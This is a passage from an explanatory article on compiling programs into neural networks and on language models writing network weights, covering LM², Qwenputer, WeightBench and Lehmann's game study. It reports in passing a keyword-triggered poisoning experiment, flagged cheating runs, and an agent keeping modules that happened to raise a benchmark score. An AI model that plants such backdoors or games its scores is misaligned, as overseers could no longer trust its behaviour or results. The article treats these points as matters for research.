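The formula gives 0 if both bits are 0, 1 if exactly one is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 if both are 1. It is therefore exact for all four possible inputs, and since it contains no position numbers, it works for sequences of any length.

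The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. On the other four, their accuracy was 0.99, 0.98, 0.67 and 0.02. Zhang and colleagues normally used sequences of ten values, so the scores don't measure how well the programs or the networks do on longer ones.

Even a formula that is correct on every input doesn't show that the network is, because the search fits the formula only to examples of the unit's behaviour from validation data. Outside the range of those examples, the network may go wrong where the formula doesn't. Anyone who wants to rely on the formula would therefore need to run it instead of the network. Friedman and colleagues' conversion avoids this problem because it translates the network exactly, including its mistakes.

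Trained networks also contain parts that a programmer would leave out. One of Zhang and colleagues' networks, which adds the current number to the previous one, learned two heads that both fetch the previous number. The output gives the first head a weight of 1.00 and the second 0.01. The researchers could shorten the programs considerably by penalising unnecessary output weights during training.

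### Replacing attention heads with Python

All these methods need either compiled weights or a specially designed network. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, studied ordinary language models, including GPT-2 and 1.1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama. They gave another language model examples of where an attention head attends and had it write a Python function that predicts the head's attention weights from the text. The 1,664 functions cost about $150 in total.

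The score for how well a function matches a head compares the function's attention weight with the head's for every pair of tokens. It is the sum of the smaller weights divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives 80% of its weight to the first token and 20% to the previous one, a function that gives all its weight to the first token scores 0.8/(1 + 0.2), or 67%. The best function for each head scored 69% on average in GPT-2, 74% in the smaller Llama and 79% in the larger one, although a table in the appendix lists lower averages for the first two, 61% and 67%. Most heads matched a function written for a different head better than the one written for them.

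Hayes and colleagues then put the functions into the models, starting with the best matches. Each function replaces only a head's attention weights, while the information the head moves still comes from the trained network. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by as little as 16%.

The programs were based on simple children's stories, but Hayes and colleagues also tested the modified models on other data: six sets of questions about science and everyday situations. Replacing up to 30 or 40% of the heads did not significantly lower the scores.

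However, many of the replaced heads hardly mattered for these questions. Deleting the same heads from GPT-2 and the smaller Llama had nearly the same effect as replacing them, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in Llama. Many of the best-matching functions just attend to the first token. The heads replaced later are better evidence, because replacing them with functions preserved more of the models' performance than deleting them did.

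### When do two networks run the same algorithm?

Two networks can compute the same answers in different ways. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to output the larger of the last two numbers, it normally calculated the answer with ReLUs. When they removed the feed-forward units, it learned to attend to the larger number and copy it.

The difference can matter on other inputs. Suppose a program should check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 exactly once. It could sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3, or it could look for duplicates and return yes if it finds none. Both methods agree on every three-number list made up of only these numbers. But for the list 1, 2, 7, the first method correctly returns no, while the second returns yes.

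*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to detect such differences without first working out either algorithm. Sun and Toneva define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can check every network, they create variants of each network they compare by changing components that have no effect on the task.

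The test takes two variants of network A and one of network B, and checks whether the first variant of A is more similar to the second than to the variant of B. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one network's internal vectors into the other's. If A and B run the same algorithm, the answer should be yes about half the time. If they run different ones, it should nearly always be yes. Sun and Toneva repeat this with the roles of A and B swapped and turn the overall share *p* of yes answers into a score,

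$$1 - |2p - 1|$$

which is 1 for *p* = ½ and 0 for *p* = 1.

To test the score on networks with known algorithms, they wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. They then used Gupta and colleagues' training method to make 100 network variants of each program. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so the algorithms could hardly be distinguished by their answers alone, but the score did distinguish them. It was high for networks based on the same program, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

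Sun and Toneva also applied the test to language models that complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If a large model and a small one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one instead. But the comparison used 200 sentences of one type, so it doesn't show that the models would agree on other kinds of text.

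Someone also still has to explain the small model, and complete explanations of language models have proved very hard to find. In December 2025, Smith and several colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there had long tried to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking models down into understandable components and describing how these work together. This proved difficult, and the need for practical safety work had become more urgent. The team now concentrates on research that could help within 18 months, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools don't give a complete account of the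 mechanism, and the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

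## Can compiled parts be built into a trained language model?

Nobody can yet explain a whole language model from its weights, but a builder can add weights to a trained model and know exactly what they compute. The trained model is called the *host model*, and the added weights form a circuit for a task the host does unreliably.

Long addition is one example. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, had an AI agent test Qwen3.8 27B on 5,070 sums of numbers up to 13 digits long, with the answers written out in words. The model got 24% right when it had to answer directly. It got 167 out of 169 right when it could reason first, but each sum took much longer.

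### Adding layers that stay silent

Chawla and Dhiman's LM² adds a story-generating circuit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small conversational model with 24 layers. The circuit takes up 40 new layers placed before the original 24. Qwen handles the conversation, and when a user asks for a story, the circuit writes it one character at a time.

Both parts use the same residual stream, so they need separate space in it. Chawla and Dhiman widen the stream from 1,024 to 5,632 entries and pad the host's matrices with zeros so that the host neither reads nor writes to the new entries. They also add 8,192 tokens to the vocabulary, one for each combination of 64 characters and 128 positions. The positions run from 0 to 127 and restart at 0 every 128 characters.

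These reserved tokens switch between the host and the circuit. On ordinary text, every part of the circuit outputs exactly zero, so the residual stream is unchanged. On a character token, the circuit writes a code for the next character and sets a flag that makes the host's layers output zero. Another added feature lowers the scores of all character tokens to about minus one million during ordinary text, so the host can't output one.

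The separation isn't quite complete. The host's attention layers still store keys for the characters of a story, even though the host adds nothing at those positions. The merge also slightly affects how the model processes ordinary text. Qwen repeatedly rescales the residual stream according to its average size, and thousands of extra entries change that average. Chawla and Dhiman adjust the host's weights to compensate, but the correction is exact only up to bfloat16 rounding.

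They compared the merged model with the original on 16 prompts, using greedy decoding. The first 32 tokens were identical on 15 prompts, and on only 11 with a larger host, Qwen3.5-4B. The different continuations may be just as good, but the host is no longer exactly the model that its developers tested.

### Compiling a trained network

The specification of LM²'s circuit is another neural network, a story generator, rather than a program that someone wrote. Chawla and Dhiman trained the generator with gradient descent on 50 million characters of children's stories, converted it to whole-number arithmetic, and compiled the result into the host. The generator's weights therefore come from training, but the way the host's new layers compute with them comes from a construction.

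To make this possible, they restricted the generator during training so that each hidden neuron is either on or off. A neuron adds up whole numbers and turns on if the sum *z* reaches a threshold θ. Two ReLU units in the host can compute this as ReLU(*z* − θ + 1) − ReLU(*z* − θ). With a threshold of 5, a sum of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a sum of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a sum of 12 gives 8 − 7 = 1.

Because of bfloat16's limit of 256, the sums have to stay small. A neuron in the first layer adds 24 numbers between −7 and 7, so its sum is always between −168 and 168. In the next two layers, a neuron adds at most 500 terms, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. Such a sum could reach 500, but the compiler can get around this by testing whether *z* is *below* the threshold:

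$$[z < \theta] = \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta-z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta-z-1)$$

If the threshold is 100 and the sum is 450, both terms are ReLUs of large negative numbers. Rounding may change those numbers, but the ReLUs still output zero. A neuron's largest and smallest possible sums are never more than 500 apart, so at least one of the two formulas always works.

The generator directly reads only the last 16 characters, but it also has eight memory tables that record what followed similar passages earlier in the story. Each table uses the last few characters to choose one of 2,048 slots, and returns the character that came next the last time that slot was chosen. Different passages can share a slot, so a table sometimes returns a character that followed another passage. The circuit reproduces these mix-ups because they are part of its specification.

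In every test, the circuit produced exactly the same text as the whole-number version, including in runs of 300 characters, both on their own and after ordinary conversation. Longer stories should also match, because the arithmetic is exact by construction. The stories are not good, though. According to Chawla and Dhiman, their characters become inconsistent within a few sentences.

The restrictions probably contribute to this. On 2,000 unseen stories, the generator scored 1.145 bits per character (lower is better), compared with 0.894 for stories260K, a tiny language model without these restrictions. This means the generator typically gives the correct next character a probability of about 45%, while stories260K gives it about 54%.

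The merged model also takes up 18.1 GB, while the host alone would need about 1.6 GB at two bytes per parameter. With the 4B host, the merged model takes up about 56 GB.

### Processors inside Qwen

LM² must be recompiled for every new story generator. *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) instead compiles a general-purpose 32-bit RISC-V processor into Qwen3.5-4B. RISC-V is a standard design that many compilers support. The processor occupies 11 layers placed before the host model's 32, and it can run programs written in C and MicroPython, a small version of Python.

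A processor needs memory that it can overwrite. Percepta's interpreter searches a growing trace for the latest value at each address, but Qwen3.5 offers a more convenient place. Three in four of its layers use *Gated DeltaNet* in place of ordinary attention. Each DeltaNet head keeps a table of numbers, *S*, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. For every token, the head updates the table using a key *k* and a value *v*:

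$$S_{\text{new}} = g\,S + w\,k\,(v - g\,S^{\top}k)^{\top}$$

The gate *g* controls how much of the old table is kept, and the write strength *w* controls how far the stored value moves towards the new one. Both usually lie between 0 and 1 in normal use, so old information fades and new information blends with it. Even with a gate of 0.999, a stored 1 would fade to 0.37 after a thousand tokens.

Agrawal sets both numbers to 1 and uses keys with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For example, to write (1, 0) into the second row of a table with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the processor uses the key (0, 1, 0). The key picks out the old value, (0, 1), and the head adds the difference between new and old, (1, −1), to that row. The row becomes exactly (1, 0), and the others are unchanged. With a write strength of ½, it would have become (0.5, 0.5), which is neither the old value nor the new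 one. A query with its 1 in the same position reads the row back.

The processor generates tokens that specify a memory row, give the value to write there and mark the end of an instruction. PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), a Korean analysis based on the project's documents, gives an average of 1.0 to 1.55 tokens per instruction for C programs.

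The processor passed the official RISC-V tests, and programs gave the same results on it as on QEMU, a widely used emulator. It also ran 18 million instructions in a row on its own outputs without an error. If these were independent tests, the error rate would very likely be below one in six million. But programs repeat the same instructions in loops, so the run covered far fewer than 18 million different cases.

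Agrawal later added a unit for calculating with many numbers at once. The resulting model, QwenPU, can run stories260K as a C program. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that this takes about 25,000 host tokens per character, while LM² needs one. A 300-character story would take about 7.5 million tokens. But the processor can run any network that fits in its memory without changing the weights.

Qwenputer also inspired *nesformer*, in which Drew Breunig (dbreunig) compiled the processor of the Nintendo Entertainment System into a Qwen3.5 model. Willison reports that the AI model Opus 5.5 built *nesformer* from two short prompts, and that it can run Super Mario Bros., though very slowly. Opus found and used a set of conformance tests for the console's processor that a programmer had published 15 years earlier. One advantage of compiling a well-known processor is that such tests already exist, as do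 emulators to compare the compiled version with.

### Small modules beside a frozen model

Adding a whole processor is a roundabout way to fix a small weakness. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes much smaller modules, each for one kind of mistake. Papailiopoulos also helped design the looped transformer with a single instruction, whose weights researchers had to work out by hand. The AI agent Claude Code wrote these modules instead. It ran a small language model on a benchmark, looked for mistakes that followed a pattern, wrote a module to fix them, and kept the module if the score improved.

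Some modules do exact calculations. Attaching a calculator raised accuracy in multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from nearly zero to 100%. Other modules make judgements that can be wrong. One that blocks mathematical questions catches about 99% of them, and one that detects mistakes and makes the model redo its reasoning raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 52% to 56%. A module that reads handwritten digits has a small trained part.

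Without any further training, the modules raised the score of Qwen3-0.6B-Base from 41% to 55% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and from 13% to 35% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about its answer. Papailiopoulos also trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, with and without the modules attached:

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning alone | Reinforcement learning with modules |
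|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68% | 80% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 54% | 60% |
| IFEval | 46% | 48% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the modules alone did about as well as reinforcement learning alone. On IFEval, they did much worse, and adding them to reinforcement learning helped little. Attaching modules after training can also work well. Eight modules raised the score of a model already trained on GSM8K from 68% to 83%.

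These gains are harder to interpret than the tests of a processor, because a search that keeps whatever raises a score can also keep modules that happen to suit the particular questions. Scores on questions not used in the search are therefore the most convincing.

According to Papailiopoulos, the host remains "bit-for-bit unchanged" until a module becomes active. This is a stronger guarantee than is possible with LM². It is plausible because the modules sit beside the host without changing its weights, so if an inactive module contributes exactly zero, every number in the host stays the same. But the guarantee ends when a module activates, even if it activates at the wrong time.

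Through reinforcement learning, the host learned when to use a module, when to switch one off, and where even a faulty one was useful. The same modules also worked in other language models, including the larger Qwen3-1.7B and some from other families, but only after Papailiopoulos refitted the connections that carry information in and out. These connections depend on how each host represents information, so they have to change even though the calculation can stay the same.

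### A perfect calculator, called correctly 97% of the time

A merged model can give a wrong answer even if its circuit never makes a mistake. The host may fail to call the circuit, call it when it shouldn't, pass it the wrong input, or misuse the result. For example, if a user asks for 4,812 × 357 but the host swaps two digits and passes on 4,182 × 357, the circuit correctly returns 1,492,974, but the answer to the user's question is 1,717,884.

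Let *c* be the share of questions on which the host calls the circuit correctly and uses the result correctly, *r* the circuit's own accuracy, and *a* the share of the remaining questions that the model still gets right. The overall accuracy is then

$$c\,r + (1-c)\,a$$

If the calculator is perfect and the host calls it correctly 97% of the time, *c* is 0.97 and *r* is 1. If the host gets the other 3% of questions wrong, *a* is 0 and the overall accuracy is 97%. If the host instead fails to call the calculator on those questions but answers 55% of them correctly on its own, the accuracy is 98.7%. A calculator that made one mistake in a million calculations would give almost the same results, so making it perfect hardly helps. Raising *c* from 97% to 99% would remove two thirds of the errors.

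The errors add up if a task needs several calculations and a single mistake spoils the result:

| Calls in the task | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 50 | 22% |

For a 99% chance of getting all ten calls right, the host would have to get each one right 99.9% of the time. The table assumes independent errors. In practice, a host that responds to a certain phrasing with a wrong call will probably do so every time, so some tasks would nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail.

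LM² shows this kind of error. Chawla and Dhiman asked the host, for each of 60 messages, whether the user wanted a story, and an ordinary program compared the host's scores for "yes" and "no". The host recognised all 30 story requests, but it also chose the story generator for four of the other 30 messages, which were requests for a haiku, a limerick, some history of the Eiffel Tower, and an answer about a story the user had read before. In those four cases, the circuit would have followed its specification exactly and produced a children's story that the user hadn't requested.

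With the larger host, all 60 decisions were correct, which is a clear improvement. But 60 messages without an error can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5%, even on messages like those tested. On unusual messages, the host's decision is as hard to predict as anything else a trained model does. The circuit has a specification and a design range, but the host has no specification that would let us work out when it will call the circuit. As in Cajal's mixed networks, a proof about the compiled part doesn't cover the trained part.

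### Would an ordinary tool do just as well?

Language models already call external tools, such as a Python interpreter, for exact calculations. Qwenputer uses the same format. The host writes a tool call, but the processor in the added layers writes the response. Agrawal compared the two methods on arithmetic questions from DeepMind:

| Questions | Qwen alone | Qwenputer | Qwen with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
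| Division of large numbers | 72.5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Multiplication of large numbers | 55% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Longer mixed calculations | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |

Each set contained 40 questions, so one question is worth 2.5 percentage points. Across the three sets, Qwenputer answered 118 of 120 questions correctly and Qwen with Python answered 117, which is no meaningful difference. Python rarely gets such calculations wrong, so the three mistakes by Qwen with Python presumably came from the host, either in its request to Python or in its final answer. Building the calculator into the weights doesn't remove that source of error.

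As with Percepta's interpreter, an external tool also takes far fewer resources to run. Agrawal's download page, divagr1925's *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*, lists 9 billion parameters, although the host model has only 4 billion, and the file takes up 18.8 GB. Developers can update an external tool without changing the model, and training the model doesn't put the tool at risk. Further training can damage compiled weights unless developers freeze them. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small story generator could run on the same computer and might need fewer resources than LM².

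A compiled circuit is stored in the same file as the model and needs no separate interpreter or connection to another service, but it can still depend on some outside software. Qwenputer uses a small driver program that loads the processor's basic software into the DeltaNet tables and keeps its trace out of Qwen's layers. LM² needs a program that manages the story requests. A fault in either program could produce a wrong result even if all the weights are correct.

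The clearest advantage of a compiled module over an external tool is direct access to the host's internal values. Some of Papailiopoulos's modules write their result straight into the host's activations, which a tool that receives only text can't do. But direct access also makes mistakes harder to spot when values pass between the host and the module. If the host writes a request containing the number 4,182, an ordinary program can detect that the user never mentioned that number. If a module takes the number directly from the activations, there is no written request to check unless the builder adds a way to record it.

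## What happens when a language model writes the weights itself?

The AI agent that wrote Papailiopoulos's modules kept whatever raised a benchmark score. A language model can also try to work out the right weights by reasoning, much as a person does when compiling a tiny program by hand. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) calls this *weight-space programming*. A general-purpose language model reads or writes another network's weights, guided by a plain-language description and without gradient descent. The networks it writes from scratch are compiled models because their weights don't come from training, even though no compiler produces them.

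In one task, Takehi and colleagues at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, an arcade game in which a paddle has to keep a ball in play. Astra received the rules and a network whose 20,486 weights were all zero, and had to supply the weights in a single reply without running any code. The resulting network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. A network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

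At the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated several of the experiments and examined Astra's network (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Only 815 of its weights are nonzero. In the first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and four calculate where it will come down. The second layer steers the paddle there, and the network ignores the bricks. Goworek and colleagues also suspect that the PPO score is low, because other researchers have reached about 679 with a tuned version, though the scoring may have differed.

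### Large tests and small ones

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reviews the eight experiments and separates those with many trials from those with only a few cases.

| Task for Astra | Result | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | Always right | 4 networks |
| Name the shape a network draws | Always right | 3 networks |
| Name the language a small text model learned | Always right | 6 attempts on 3 models |
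| Find which of two models flatters its users | Failed from the weights, right after seeing attention patterns | 4 attempts, then 3 pairs |
| Repair the controller of a simulated car | Success rose from 0% to 100% | 1,024 runs after the repair |
| Write networks for three arcade games | Far better than PPO on Breakout, slightly worse on Asterix, much worse on Seaquest | 1,000 games each |
| Write a network for Go on a small board | Won 54–55% against two small PPO networks, and 81–84% if Astra could test its network first | 2,000 games per opponent |
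| Stop a language model from repeating itself | Score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1% | 500 questions |

The evidence on reading weights is weak. Random guessing between two models would be right three times out of three in one of every eight attempts, and Astra was never more than 62% confident when choosing among three languages. One finding about the text models is stronger. Astra identified from the weights which attention heads copy earlier text, and its list exactly matched measurements of all three models.

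The results on writing and repair come from much larger tests, but a thousand plays of a game only show how good one network is. Astra wrote one network for each game, and another attempt could have produced a much better or worse one. In Goworek and colleagues' replication, three new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra's networks did somewhat better on Asterix than in the original experiment, but reached only half the original score on Seaquest.

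Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra was reproducing a Breakout network from its training data. They asked it to write networks for two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. These networks scored 515 on average, while a network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version. Astra must therefore have worked from the rules it received.

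### Reading the first layer

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that the phrase "just by looking at the raw weights" applies to only three of the eight experiments. Those three involved networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, Astra analysed the weights with Python.

A person can often name a game from 17,253 numbers because the input format shows what the first-layer weights represent. Each of these weights belongs to a known cell of the board and a labelled kind of object, such as "agent" or "obstacle". During training, the weights for cells where an object never appears stay small. In Breakout, the large "agent" weights therefore lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned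 these weights into a heatmap with three lines of Python, and most of the games are easy to recognise from it.

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original experiment to see whether Astra could read more than the layout. In one, Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. It also usually missed how the other two games work. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) similarly concludes that models reading weights rely more on local arithmetic and familiar patterns than on tracing the computation.

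Goworek and colleagues poisoned a small language model during training to make it write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Given this model and a clean one, Astra picked out the poisoned one in all ten attempts, but it never found the keyword. Someone would need to know the keyword to predict when the model fails, so Astra's failure to find it limits how far reading weights can help predict a network's behaviour on untested inputs.

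### Repairing a language model

The most publicised result concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that tends to get stuck in loops. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra found that the residual stream shifts in a consistent direction when the model is looping. It then edited two layers to push the stream the opposite way, changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. After the edit, 33% of answers hit the limit. Scores on school maths problems and instruction following also rose sharply. A Hugging Face engineer has since rebuilt the edited model and rerun the tests.

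The edit helped by reducing looping rather than by adding mathematical ability. When Takehi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

Astra also did a lot of searching. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the attempt took 20.3 hours, including a service outage, with 80 Python runs and up to 50 requests to run the model on practice questions. A separate attempt with 25 requests reached only 14.1% on MATH-500. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) showed that a standard optimisation method can choose the weights to change in a couple of minutes, with an eighth as many changes. Someone must still identify the loop direction and set up the problem for this method, and Astra's reasoning arguably mattered most in those steps.

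*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is designed to separate reasoning from trial and error by strictly limiting how often an agent can run the network it is editing. Its 42 tasks are scored from 0 to 1, with deductions for damaging other abilities. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model on most kinds of task, averaged 0.93 for reading networks, 0.86 for writing them from scratch and 0.57 for repairing them. The repair average excludes the four tasks about reasoning loops. No agent repaired a language model nearly as well as a gradient-based method did.

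Some WeightBench tasks involve an impossible edit, such as giving a model knowledge it never learned, which the agent should refuse to make. The three Claude models scored about 0.5 on these tasks, roughly the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. All the scores are lower bounds, because runs the software flagged for possible cheating count as zero until someone reviews them.

### Twenty unpublished games

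Takehi and colleagues used Breakout, which is a famous game, and did not compare Astra's networks with ordinary programs. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, made that comparison and used 20 unpublished puzzle games. Nine language models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the weights. The games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and involve tasks such as planning a route through a changing maze or matching colours within a limited number of moves.

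Each writer received a game's source code, but Lehmann had removed all code for solving the game and about half the levels, always including the last. Every game also had several visual styles, usually ten, and the writer could see only five of them. It had to produce one of three kinds of player:

- weights for a fixed network with 57,289 parameters, part of which runs 128 times per move so that it can, for example, spread a signal through a maze one cell at a time
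- a network of its own design, including all the weights
- a Python program

The writers had no tools, and the rules for networks forbade training, fitting and searching for weights. With feedback, a writer could revise its player up to three times after seeing how the player did on the visible levels. Lehmann then tested the player on the held-out levels. These are the success rates with feedback for the four strongest writers. The third column shows the rates for Python programs under limits similar to those on the writers' own networks.

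| Writer | Fixed network | Own network | Limited Python | Unlimited Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 87% | 98% |

The networks respond to the board. When they were shown the same picture at every step, they solved at most 4% of held-out attempts. Replaying the solution to the most similar visible level solved under 3%.

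Success on visible levels only roughly predicted success on the others. Astra's fixed networks succeeded in 78% of attempts on visible levels in an unfamiliar style, 56% on held-out levels, and 40% on the final level. For the four main writers together, the fixed networks' success also fell with difficulty, from 89% on easy games to 27% on hard ones and 0% on the single very hard game, while Python's stayed at 96% or above.

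A writer apparently has to be able to program a game before it can write a good network for it. Without feedback, a network solved at least half of the held-out attempts only when the same writer's Python program did too. But being able to program the game wasn't enough, since the five weaker writers' programs solved 45% to 86% without feedback, while their networks solved only 6% to 25%.

### The rules against a few examples

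Lehmann also trained the fixed network by gradient descent on the visible levels. The best version, which learned by imitating a perfect solver, solved 95% of the visible starting positions but succeeded in only 11% of the held-out attempts, compared with 56% for Astra's weights.

This doesn't show that writing weights works better than learning them, because the writers could read all the rules in the source code, whereas the trained network was trained on only 15 to 30 level starts per game, plus variations on them. For example, the code specifies how the game draws its objects, and the prompt warned writers about new visual styles, so they could design networks that don't depend on particular colours. Training on a few examples doesn't force a network to do the same. In unfamiliar styles, the trained network's success rate fell from 92% to 13% even on the levels it had trained on, while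 that of Astra's weights fell by one percentage point.

Lehmann tried to supply some of the missing information by shuffling colours and flipping boards in the training data. The network then failed to learn even the visible levels within the training budget, so this doesn't show how well a trained network would do with the same information.

When Lehmann included the held-out levels in the training data, the network solved 90% of them, compared with 56% for Astra's weights, so its size and structure were not the obstacle. But the trained network's score fell to 26% when the colours changed, while Astra's weights did as well as before.

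### Programs in the form of networks

In the networks that the main writers designed, on average 93% of the parameters are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. In the fixed network, 97% of the written weights are zero. Gradient descent almost never produces weights like these.

The networks use these numbers to build logical operations. NOT is 1 − min(ReLU(*x*), 1), which turns 0 into 1 and any positive whole number into 0. AND is the product *ab*, which is 1 only if *a* and *b* are both 1. Multiplication can also replace an "if" statement. If *c* is 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise, then *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *b* equals *a* when the condition holds and *b* when it doesn't.

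The fixed network is at a disadvantage mainly because the writers can't choose the steps and their order. Its inability to multiply two of its own values explains little of the gap. When Lehmann let the main writers rearrange the fixed network's operations freely, their average success rose from 43% to 73%. Adding more operations, including multiplication, raised it to 79%.

Python is still the better format for these games. Even under similar limits, Python programs solved 91% on average. Programs without those limits took a median of 0.8 milliseconds per move on one processor thread, compared with about 36 milliseconds for the networks.

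The study's rules favoured program-like networks because they forbade fitting, and each game has a compact program that solves it. Handwritten digit recognition has no such program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit classifier without giving it any images, and its networks classified 50% of digits correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of every digit gets 82%, and training the same network gets 97%. Astra had designed detectors for strokes and loops, which recognised most 0s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

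### One ten-millionth of noise

People might still prefer a network to a program if further training could improve the network. Lehmann tested this on 18 written fixed networks and found them very fragile. The table shows their success on held-out levels with random noise added to each array of weights in proportion to its typical size (root mean square).

| Noise | Fixed network | Own network |
|---|---|---|
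| None | 51% | 95% |
| One ten-millionth | 31% | 72% |
| One ten-thousandth | 5% | 44% |

Most of the damage from the smallest noise came through weights that should have been exactly zero. When Lehmann added noise only to the other weights, the fixed networks still solved 45%. Many of these networks use large multipliers and numbers that are meant to cancel out. Suppose one layer computes 1 − 1 = 0 for "no wall here", and two later layers each multiply by 10,000 so that any positive value clearly counts as "wall". If the first result is 0.0000001 instead of 0, it becomes 10, and the network acts as if there were a wall. Repeating a block 128 times gives such an error many chances to spread.

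PPO changes weights by far more than that. In a test on six games, Astra's fixed networks fell from 61% to 2% after a single update. A random change of the same size did about as much damage, so the size of the change mattered more than its direction. Smaller steps did less damage but didn't lead to improvement.

Weights can include a safety margin, as Loom's do, and some language models can add one on request. Lehmann asked for networks that tolerate noise of one thousandth, and Astra's solved 53% with that noise and 60% without it. But the first PPO update reduced their solve rate to 7%. It changed some arrays by more than 1%, about ten times the noise the networks were designed to tolerate.

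Training the writers' designs from scratch also failed. Astra's networks solved 89% with the written weights and 1% with learned ones. In nearly half of these networks, at least 99% of the weights received no gradient at the start, so training had almost no signal for improving them. Lehmann's experiments on continued training covered only PPO, and the written networks worked on only three or four of the six games. Gentler training methods or tasks with more frequent rewards might give better results.

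The number format can change what a written network does. TF32, a format that graphics cards use to speed up calculations, keeps 11 significant binary digits instead of the usual 24. Switching to it altered decisions in 11 of 60 written networks. Such changes matter more when the networks control real machines. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports using weights written by language models to steer a real tractor.

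### What a compiler would add

A compiler starts from a program that already defines the correct output for every input. The language models in Lehmann's study started from a game's source code, which determines what each move does but not which move to make. They therefore had to invent a strategy as well as encode it in weights, and the only specification of that strategy was the explanation in their replies.

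Lehmann checked these explanations in five of the best fixed networks by predicting the effect of switching off particular parts, and 14 of the 17 predictions were right. In a maze game, for instance, disabling the part that the writer described as spreading through the maze cut success from 97% to 0%. The explanations therefore seem broadly accurate for successful networks. But they are too imprecise to determine the correct move on an unusual board, so a wrong move could come from a bad strategy or from weights that don't implement the strategy.

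Also, no theorem links any description to the weights, as one does for every program written in Cajal, so each new network needs its own tests. Quality varies a lot even among networks written by the same model. Only 31 of Astra's 60 fixed networks solved at least half of the held-out attempts.

Language models can sometimes recover a specification after the weights are written. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to two language models, which separately translated it into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested, even on boards that can't occur in the game. People could then study the Python to predict the network's behaviour, although agreement on tested positions doesn't prove that the programs match the network on every input. The translation was probably easy because the network is small and its units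 switch fully on or off.

The language model could also write only the program and leave the weights to a compiler. In Lehmann's tests, Astra's Python players succeeded on every held-out attempt, while its fixed networks failed on 44%, so most of the mistakes came from turning a good strategy into weights. A compiler for such players would have to support the operations they use, but programmers could then check the network against the program, as PARAT's users can.

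## Would knowing the algorithm make an AI system safe?

A network that follows its program exactly can still do harm if the program solves the wrong problem. This can happen when people use a SAT solver for planning. Each variable stands for a possible action, the clauses encode the requirements, and any assignment that satisfies all the clauses is a plan.

### A correct plan that leaves a hospital without backup power

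Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, A and B, and a technician has to service each of them on Monday or Tuesday. Four variables describe the options:

- x1: service A on Monday
- x2: service A on Tuesday
- x3: service B on Monday
- x4: service B on Tuesday

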